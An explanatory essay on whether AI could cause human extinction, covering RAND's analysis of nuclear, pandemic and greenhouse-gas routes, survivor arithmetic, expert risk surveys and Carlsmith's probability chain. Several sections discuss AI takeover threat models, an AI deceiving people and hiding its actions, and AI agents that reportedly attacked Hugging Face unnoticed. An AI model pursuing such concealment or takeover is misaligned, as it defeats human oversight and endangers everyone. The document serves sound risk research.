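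The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference far too small to show that AI helped or hindered. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

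The trial was much less sensitive than Hong and colleagues had planned. They had expected about 19 per cent of people without AI and 40 per cent of people with it to complete the core sequence. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. AI may therefore still have helped, but the result is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling laboratory equipment is easier to learn by watching.

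Real attackers would face difficulties that the trial left out. They would have to set up a laboratory and obtain materials without attracting attention, and then carry out the whole process. But they might also have more than eight weeks, more experience and better models.

Developers' own tests have had more worrying results, but they have mostly measured tasks easier than laboratory work. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by asking people without expertise to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63 per cent on average, against 25 per cent for those with only the internet. Claude Opus 4 was also one of the models available in Hong and colleagues' trial. A model can evidently improve a novice's written plans much more than their laboratory work.

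Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) similarly treats the model as having "High" biological capability, like other recent OpenAI models. The company uses this label for systems that could meaningfully help people with basic training to create known biological threats. Both decisions are judgements about how cautious to be with newer models, and neither comes from a repeat of the laboratory trial.

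Even a very capable AI assistant would give a small group only part of what it needed to cause human extinction. The group would have to kill everyone who escaped the first attack, while those survivors knew about the danger and the world's transport and communications had probably broken down. The group's own members would also have to die, and unless they lived until the end, they would have to leave the search for the last survivors to machines that could keep working without them.

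## Whether any physical means could kill every human

To kill every human, a machine or a person would need a physical means of reaching everyone alive. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, looked for such a means in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, May 2025).

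### How RAND tested its own hypothesis

The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer says they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. They then tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease and changes to the climate. They counted a scenario only if nobody survived, and they did not consider whether an AI would try to carry it out.

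A single convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis. Three failures wouldn't prove it, because some other means might still work.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's verdicts, which differ for each case.

| Means | RAND's verdict | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction | People are too numerous and dispersed |
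| Disease | The team couldn't rule it out | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Deliberate warming with industrial gases | A true extinction threat, but AI's role in it is unclear | Someone would have to make vast amounts in secret |

Vermeer's magazine article is a little more definite about disease than the report. He calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, whereas the report says the team couldn't determine whether its scenario was likely.

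### Reach and lethality

People can survive a catastrophe because it fails to kill them or because it never reaches them. If *P* is the population, *r* the share of people it reaches and *d* the share of those people it kills, then

survivors = P × (1 − r × d)

| Share of people reached | Share of those killed | Survivors out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 820 million |
| 100% | 99.99% | 820,000 |
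| 99.9% | 99.99% | 9 million |
| 99.9% | 100% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99999% | 100% | 820 |

If a weapon cannot reach one person in a thousand, 8.2 million people will survive, however deadly it is. A weapon that reached everyone and killed 99.99 per cent of them would leave about 820,000 survivors, a tenth as many.

The RAND team points out that an attacker might combine several means, so that each could be less lethal. If two catastrophes each killed 99.9 per cent of people, and surviving the first did not change a person's odds of surviving the second, only 8,200 people would be left. More would probably survive, because people who escaped the first by living on a remote island would have a better than average chance of escaping the second for the same reason. If the same 0.1 per cent were out of reach both times, the second catastrophe would kill none of them.

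### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. If these were spread evenly over the world's land, there would be one for every 12,000 square kilometres, an area about the size of Qatar. Vermeer's team concluded that the explosions couldn't hit everyone directly and that there were too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

Most of the deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from hunger. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that burning cities may send smoke into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the clouds. No rain falls there to wash the smoke out, so it can stay up for years, spread around the globe and block sunlight. Crops then fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

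Research teams disagree about how bad the effects of a nuclear war would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites one team's estimates that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Another team expects less soot and milder effects. Even the higher estimate would leave about 3 billion people alive.

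Congress asked for a review of the evidence, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) still describes scientists as divided. The National Academies find the greatest uncertainty at the start of the causal chain, in how fires burn and what they emit, and at the end, in how ecosystems and societies respond. Uncertainty also compounds along the chain. If three successive estimates could each be wrong by a factor of two, the final answer could be wrong by a factor of eight.

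Vermeer argues that even warheads aimed at the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. This is only partly reassuring, because researchers disagree about whether humans would survive such an impact.

Geography is a stronger reason to expect survivors. Climate models suggest that islands in the Southern Hemisphere would suffer less from a nuclear winter than the north would. According to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a severe nuclear winter might cool New Zealand by up to 5 degrees, and estimates of the country's crop losses range from 8 to 61 per cent. New Zealand exports most of the food it produces, so its five million people could probably feed themselves even after the larger loss, as long as farms kept running. *No Place to Hide?* warns that fuel and medicines can quickly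 run short on islands that don't make their own. Those shortages could kill many people, but people lived in New Zealand for centuries without engines or modern medicine.

### Disease

People spread infectious diseases to one another, so a disease, unlike a warhead, doesn't have to be delivered to every town. Vermeer's team thought that an engineered disease could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help it spread quickly around the world. But they found that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and an AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way.

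Isolation has protected a whole population from a pandemic before. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa closed its harbour and recorded no deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let in a ship with infected passengers and lost about a fifth of its people. Closing off a community in this way depends on warning, so a disease that people noticed late would reach more communities before they could react. But some people, such as the uncontacted tribes of the Amazon, are already isolated and would not need a warning.

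Natural diseases provide little evidence that a pandemic could kill every human. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. The same death rate worldwide would leave 820 million people alive. Disease contributed to only 3.7 per cent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, and he knows of no credible account in which a natural pandemic is the main cause of human extinction. This record is less informative about engineered diseases, because natural ones evolve to spread rather than to kill every host.

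### Deliberate warming

The RAND team judged that ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move to places that remained habitable, even if that meant the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make all of Earth uninhabitable for humans.

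Of RAND's cases, only warming from greenhouse gases would reach people everywhere. The gases would mix through the whole atmosphere, so islands and closed borders would not keep the heat out. People might survive for a time in cooled shelters, but for centuries they would have to power and repair the shelters and grow food inside them.

It would be hard to make so much gas without being stopped. In 2018, air samples showed scientists that somebody was still producing a gas that governments had banned for damaging the ozone layer. The extra emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year, and within a year other researchers had traced much of the gas to eastern China. A secret programme that released 300 million tonnes over 30 years would emit nearly 800 times as much each year. The RAND team doesn't claim to know what AI would contribute to such a scheme. Its strongest candidate for a means of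 killing everyone is therefore something a human organisation could also attempt, if governments let it.

### Means that nobody has built

RAND's three cases leave out technologies that don't exist yet, although people who are nearly certain of doom often expect a superintelligence to invent its own weapons. The usual example is nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that tiny self-copying machines could spread out of control and consume the living world, a scenario now known as "grey goo". Such machines could reach almost anywhere, since they could copy themselves wherever they found suitable material.

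The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that no machine could pick up and place atoms in the way this seemed to require. Drexler replied that Smalley had attacked a design he had never proposed. In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix wrote that manufacturing at this scale would not need free-roaming, self-copying machines. Very small things can copy themselves, as bacteria do, but bacteria face limits on food and energy and compete with other organisms. Nobody has shown that a self-copying machine could escape those limits.

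A newer worry is "mirror life". Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed or right-handed form, and all known life uses the same form of each. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. ÓhÉigeartaigh recounts that a group of leading scientists called in 2024 for a halt to research aimed at creating them. The group thinks such organisms would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants.

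Other biologists object that nobody is close to making a mirror bacterium, and that broad restrictions could delay useful work on mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. The scientists who raised the alarm warned of harm on an unprecedented scale, which is weaker than a claim that everyone would die.

### How few people could recover

Estimates of the smallest population that could recover range from fewer than 100 people to many thousands, partly because they answer different questions.

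The lowest estimates of how many people a population needs to survive come from studies of space travel. *Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) simulated a 6,300-year voyage to another star. Every simulated crew that started with 98 people arrived, as long as it avoided inbreeding and adjusted its births each year to the number of people on board. With 25 couples and a complete ban on inbreeding, about half the crews died out. Even a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years when women had an average of two children, whatever the state of the population.

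Survivors of a catastrophe on Earth would have more room than the crew of an interstellar ship, though no computer would plan their families and no ship would supply their food. *World ships* (2020) traces part of the disagreement over crew sizes to this difference in room. The anthropologist John Moore proposed about 150 people, reasoning that small groups of hunter-gatherers had lasted for thousands of years. Cameron Smith, who proposed at least 14,000, objected that those groups could move to new land after a disaster, and that other groups carried on if one died out. A ship has no such "geographical reserve". People scattered over the Earth would have one, unless the catastrophe had ruined the land around them.

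American Scientist's *A Magic Number?* (2010) reports a higher standard from ecologists, about 5,000 adults for all kinds of species, but this is the number needed to last for one to ten million years. One genetic study suggests that human ancestors survived with fewer, falling to about 1,280 breeding individuals some 900,000 years ago and staying near that level for more than 100,000 years. Smithsonian Magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest* includes a sceptic's warning that the total population was probably much larger than the breeding population, and that a shorter crash might have skewed the result.

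Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, puts the minimum population needed for genetic diversity at 100 to 1,000 people. A smaller population wouldn't necessarily die out. She notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although they have higher rates of several inherited diseases.

Rodriguez thinks survivors would be more likely to die from failed harvests or other local disasters than from a shortage of genes. Their knowledge would matter as much as their numbers. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died because they didn't know how to hunt in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for thousands of years. But Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, who already know how to feed themselves. Her best guess is that extinction becomes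 more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

Having many separate groups helps a great deal. If each of *n* groups has a chance *p* of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die is

pⁿ

Suppose 820,000 survivors form 82 groups of 10,000. If each group independently has a 90 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that they all do is about 0.02 per cent. Even if each group's chance of dying out is 99 per cent, the chance that they all do is only about 44 per cent.

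Rodriguez cautions that the calculation is too optimistic if the groups' fates are linked. A drought in Patagonia doesn't spoil the harvest in Norway, but a machine searching for survivors would threaten people in both places. A deliberate search is therefore much more dangerous to the last survivors than bad luck, so the RAND team paid close attention to what a machine could do after the first attack.

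### What the machine would need

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. An AI may well gain them together, since one clever enough to take over factories would probably also be good at deceiving people.

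The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how far AI models can get by themselves in simulated cyberattacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the oldest model completed an average of 1.7 steps and the newest 9.8, with the same amount of computation. In an attack on a simulated industrial control system, the kind that runs power stations and factories, the newest models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps.

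The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 went further in that it hit a real company. But the agents broke into computers that held AI models and data, not ones that ran heavy machinery. Running a chemical plant for years is also harder than breaking into it. It needs deliveries, repairs and staff, and the staff would notice if the plant began to make something else.

Researchers from the same institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere tested how well 19 models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain in conversations about political issues. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) found that extra training could make a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent more. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A change of opinion after one conversation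 is a much smaller step than helping with a project that would kill the helper. However, an AI might not have to win people over to its real aim. It could pay them for tasks that looked innocent. OpenAI failed to notice that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face, which suggests that concealment can sometimes work without much persuasion.

Present machines are furthest from meeting the fourth requirement. The Sociable quotes the report's judgement that if enough people died, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, or about one for every 770 workers worldwide. Most are fixed arms that repeat a programmed task, and people install and repair them. Their number grew by 9 per cent that year. At that rate, robots would take about 77 years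 to match the number of workers today. If robots built one another and their number doubled every year, they would take less than ten years.

Having many machines wouldn't be enough to free an AI from depending on people. The Dutch company ASML makes all the equipment that prints the most advanced computer chips, and each unit has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. An AI that killed those suppliers' staff would have to make the parts itself or manage with the chips it already had until they wore out.

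### Extinction without an aim to kill

RAND's first requirement, an intent to cause extinction, is the easiest to question. Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That is reasonable for the three cases they studied, since nobody would make hundreds of millions of tonnes of a powerful warming gas without noticing what it did, but it doesn't show that extinction always requires intent.

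ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that an AI could cause human extinction simply through indifference to human survival. For example, the waste heat and gases from a vast machine industry would reach everyone without the AI having to search for survivors.

Such machines wouldn't need to aim for extinction and, if they had already taken over, they wouldn't need to hide what they were doing. Two of RAND's four requirements would then no longer apply. The other two would be harder to meet, because the machines would have to control enough equipment to overheat the planet and run it all without human workers.

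A side effect could kill every human only if it were worldwide and lasted longer than people could shelter from it.

### What a takeover would change

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, thinks the RAND team overlooked that conquerors usually take power without killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI might likewise need to kill very few people to take power, or perhaps none if it could manipulate them. Once humans could no longer resist, it could cause their extinction by any means, over any length of time. The Observatory also objects that nobody can know which means a machine far more intelligent than humans would choose, so ruling out three of them proves little.

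This reply weakens RAND's case considerably. An island community that could outlast an epidemic would struggle to outlast a ruler that watches the whole planet and never dies. The comparison with Rotterdam is less convincing for the last survivors. The German occupiers relied on Dutch officials and police, and on a population that knew it had lost. People in a remote valley who had never heard of the new ruler wouldn't surrender to it, so it would still have to find them. A machine that had already won would also have less reason to search for them.

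Nor does unlimited time guarantee success, because survivors can have children. Suppose the machine finds and kills a share *q* of the remaining people each year, while births would otherwise increase their number by a share *g*. After *t* years, the population is

N(t) = N(0) × [(1 + g) × (1 − q)]ᵗ

If 820,000 people survived and their population grew by 2 per cent a year, a machine that found 10 per cent of them annually would reach the last person in about 160 years. At 5 per cent it would take about 430 years, and at 1 per cent it would never finish, because the population would keep growing. A real search would probably slow down, since the machine would find people near roads and cities first and the best-hidden people last.

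## How these routes compare with other existential risk analyses

Researchers who study human extinction also study asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war and pandemics, and they have much better evidence about some of these risks than others. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody can work out a rate for machine takeovers because none has happened.

### Evidence from the past

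Humans and their ancestors have survived natural hazards for a very long time, which limits how dangerous those hazards can be. If the chance of extinction in any year is μ, the chance of surviving for *T* years is

(1 − μ)^T

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the annual risk of human extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. At that level of risk, the genus *Homo* would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of surviving its roughly two million years. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites this limit and adds the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that early humans didn't depend on a fragile global civilisation.

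Scientists can also estimate how often particular disasters happen. After Congress ordered a study of catastrophic risks in 2022, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed six hazards for RAND in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. They estimate that an asteroid about three kilometres wide, large enough to devastate the world, hits Earth about once every 10 million years. Supereruptions happen about once every 15,000 years, so the chance of one in the next century is about 0.7 per cent. The chance that one causes extinction is much smaller, since volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could kill everyone.

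The same survival formula is much less reassuring about nuclear war. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the annual risk were 2.8 per cent, the world would have had a 10 per cent chance of getting through those 81 years without a nuclear war, and that risk would make one 94 per cent likely within a century. Near misses add some information, but historians disagree about how close each one came to war. Willis and colleagues found estimates for this century ranging from negligible to more than 80 per cent. Climate models can help to estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war.

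Engineered pandemics have partial precedents. Natural epidemics provide evidence about how diseases spread, and a leak from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. But nobody is known to have caused a pandemic with an engineered disease. Willis and colleagues therefore describe the evidence on natural pandemics as strong but that on engineered ones as thin.

The case that machines could take over rests on arguments about their goals, laboratory experiments and incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. In 2024 Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling, and called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain. Researchers have since learned more about how AI agents misbehave, but not about how often misbehaviour would lead to a takeover. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cites the 2026 International AI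 Safety Report's conclusion that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control.

Machines capable of taking over have never existed, so the lack of a precedent doesn't show that future machines will be safe. Similarly, nobody in 1944 could have estimated the danger of nuclear war by counting past nuclear wars, because nuclear weapons didn't exist yet.

### Speed, reach and recovery

All of these hazards could affect the whole world, but they would give people different amounts of time to respond and leave survivors with different problems.

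| Hazard | How quickly it could kill | Response to human defences | What survivors would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid or supereruption | Hours nearby, then years of failed harvests | None | Dust and gas that clear over time |
| Nuclear war | Minutes to hours, then years of famine | Governments adapt, but can also agree to stop | Smoke that clears over time |
| Engineered pandemic | Weeks to years | The organism evolves but can't plan | A disease that might persist |
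| Machine takeover | Days to decades, depending on the route | Machines could plan around defences | Machines that might still be in control |

The third column matters most for the comparison. In 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. Asteroids can't adapt to this defence, but a hostile machine could study the defences against it, including any published ones, and look for a way around them.

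Recovery from an AI disaster would also be harder to plan for. Willis and colleagues suggested food stockpiles for a nuclear war and faster medical development for a pandemic, but for AI they entered "not applicable" under response and recovery because they were too unsure what the disaster would look like. They did suggest preventive measures for AI, such as keeping humans in charge of high-risk decisions and being able to undo changes to an AI system.

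The hazards also overlap. Willis and colleagues think AI could disempower humans and also increase the danger from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. In Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, Stuart Russell describes a machine that spreads new diseases or tricks people into a nuclear war, though he thinks human misuse of AI is the greater danger over the next year or two. If terrorists used AI to design a disease, an analyst could reasonably classify this as an AI risk or an engineered pandemic, but counting it as both would exaggerate the total risk.

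One disaster can also leave people less able to deal with the next. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but that a world recovering from one might be unable to deflect an asteroid. RAND researchers have reached different conclusions about nuclear war. The 2024 assessment says the ecological damage from a nuclear war could result in extinction. A year later, Vermeer's team found no plausible way for that to happen. Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon worked on both reports.

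### Estimates by cause

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, including one in ten for AI with the wrong goals and one in 10,000 for asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars together. He intended these figures to be the right order of magnitude. His figures for separate causes add up to 19 per cent, but because two could occur in the same century, the chance of at least one is about 18 per cent if they are independent, or roughly one in six.

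The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and published the results in 2023. Over several months, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events, tried to change one another's minds.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its third survey, the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, had 2,778 respondents. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts carried out the fourth in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. A panel answered questions in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

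All the percentages below are medians, apart from Ord's.

| Source and date | Who answered | Outcome | AI | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Participants | Extinction before 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Ord alone | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | 6% |
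| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.07% | 1% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2024, in Portfolio | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | not asked | not asked | not asked |
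| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts, assuming slow AI progress | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts, assuming rapid AI progress | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 10% | no figure | no figure | 15% |

AI is at or near the top of every list that compares existential risks. In 2008, the Oxford participants rated weapons made with nanotechnology as dangerous as AI, at 5 per cent each. Far fewer people now worry about those weapons, although nobody has shown that they are impossible. Expert concern evidently depends partly on which technologies are advancing at the time.

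### Different questions and different people

The table's three figures of 10 per cent for AI refer to different outcomes. The 2026 panel's outcome could leave more than seven billion people alive. AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment, so a respondent could give a high figure while expecting nobody to die. Its question also had no deadline. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a probability of avoiding extinction means little without a time period and a set of assumptions.

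People often leave out these details when they repeat the numbers. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes Ord's one in ten as a chance of extinction, though Ord was estimating existential catastrophe. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines summarised the 2023 survey as a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's figure for extinction from AI as near 3 per cent but doesn't mention that the superforecasters' figure was about an eighth of that.

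Small changes in wording can also change the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely any future advance in AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and others how likely humans' inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome. The second question covers fewer possibilities, so its answer should be no higher, yet its median was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date researchers forecast differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about reaching human-level machine intelligence or automating all labour.

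AI Impacts' median rose from 5 to 10 per cent, but the average answer rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median from one round number to the next. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that in 2023 between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the 2024 survey 51 per cent did, just enough to move the median to 10.

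Neither number represents a consensus. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of researchers in the 2024 survey put the risk at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more.

The answers also depend on who chooses to respond. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its 2024 survey and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. It thinks the survey probably under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences it drew its list from. Scientific American raised the possibility that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, saying that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate its robustness.

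Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience who answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before a talk on the subject. Their average answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times that of the AI researchers in 2023. Their question was about unimpeded AI development, which may explain some of the difference, but people who attend such a talk are also likely to be worried already.

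*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10 per cent, and 90 per cent of the models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, which is far less variation than among human experts. The models probably learned from text that discusses the human surveys, so their agreement may mean little, and their answers shouldn't count as 241 further opinions.

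### Why superforecasters and AI specialists disagreed

In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. The specialists gave a 12 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of people within a five-year period, and the superforecasters gave about 2 per cent. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives about one in four for the specialists and one in six for the superforecasters. This is a crude comparison of medians, but it suggests that the groups disagreed more about whether a catastrophe would happen than about whether it would kill everyone.

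Part of the gap may come from how people join each group. Somebody who thinks AI could end the world has a good reason to specialise in it. Superforecasters have done well by starting from how often similar events have happened. That works for elections and border disputes, but it gives a very low starting estimate for something that has never happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people from both sides to look for the source of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried group, all experts, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. Neither side changed its estimate much. They also looked for tests that would have a result by 2030, and one of the best they found was expected to close only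 about a twentieth of the gap.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would seriously harm humanity in that time through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly the world could change.

The tournament's short-term questions provide a limited check on both groups' forecasts. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and experts at 8.6 per cent. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across all the questions with known answers, however, the groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the others.

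Superforecasters are sometimes more pessimistic than experts about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, superforecasters gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, while experts gave 62 per cent.

### Carlsmith's chain

Surveys rarely show how people reached their estimates. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set out his reasoning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided the danger into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

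| Step, by 2070 | Chance |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands strategy | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
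| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

This is the chance of a catastrophe through disempowerment, which people could survive. If extinction followed half the time, the probability of extinction would be about 2.6 per cent. If a takeover would kill everyone a quarter of the time, as Greenblatt estimates, it would be about 1.3 per cent.

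Carlsmith first made the report public in 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He may not have changed his mind much about any one step, because modest changes compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Raising the probability of each of the first five steps by 10 percentage points increases the result to 12 per cent, and lowering each by 10 points reduces it to 1.8 per cent.

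Reviewers who used the same six steps disagreed far more than that. Thorstad's figures came to 0.00002 per cent and Soares's to more than 77 per cent. Setting out the steps helps two people see where they disagree, but not which of them is right.

### Multiplying steps and adding routes

Breaking a risk into a long chain of steps can make it look too small. In one version of this mistake, which Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy", people give each step a moderate probability, forgetting that the later steps are more likely if the earlier ones have happened. Suppose two steps each have a 50 per cent chance but always occur together. Multiplying their probabilities gives 25 per cent, but the chance that both occur is 50 per cent. Carlsmith tried to avoid this by making each estimate conditional on the previous steps, but people find it hard to imagine fully that several unlikely things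 have already happened.

A chain also covers only one route. Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate therefore leaves out the danger from people who deliberately use AI to kill, from wars that AI makes more likely and from an economy that no longer feeds people.

Engineers analyze multiple routes to a disaster by drawing a fault tree, working backwards from the disaster through its possible causes. They join causes with an AND gate if all of them must occur, multiplying the conditional probabilities, and with an OR gate if any one is enough.

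Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum applied this method to AI in *A model of pathways to artificial superintelligence catastrophe for risk and decision analysis* (2017). Their tree concerns a machine that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself. It includes the machine's features and the ways people might fail to manage it, and it marks where people could intervene. Barrett and Baum offered it as a basis for later calculations and gave no overall probability.

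Baum, Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy then used the approach to compare Bostrom with Goertzel, who is more optimistic. They looked at three disagreements: whether people could check a machine's values, whether people could give it good ones, and whether it could develop good ones by itself. Changing the answers had a large effect on the estimated risk, so a fault tree is more useful for finding which disagreements matter than for settling them.

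Adding up the branches of an OR gate can make a risk look too large. For two routes, A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose each of five routes to a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 41 per cent, which is less than their sum of 50 per cent. If all five happen when, and only when, one event does, such as the invention of a superintelligence with bad goals, the chance is only 10 per cent. The routes to extinction from AI share many causes, including fast progress and poor oversight, so an analyst can't combine their probabilities without estimating how much the routes overlap.

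The 2026 panel faced this problem when it tried to separate AI from other causes. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI assuming rapid progress, and about 30 per cent assuming slow progress. Some participants thought AI would be involved in so much that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others regarded the main non-AI dangers as large risks of their own.

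### The public warnings

The 2023 Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning from the Center for AI Safety, gave no probability, date or mechanism, so people could sign it without agreeing on any of these numbers. It also didn't claim that AI, pandemics and nuclear war were equally likely to cause extinction. Its signatories included Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

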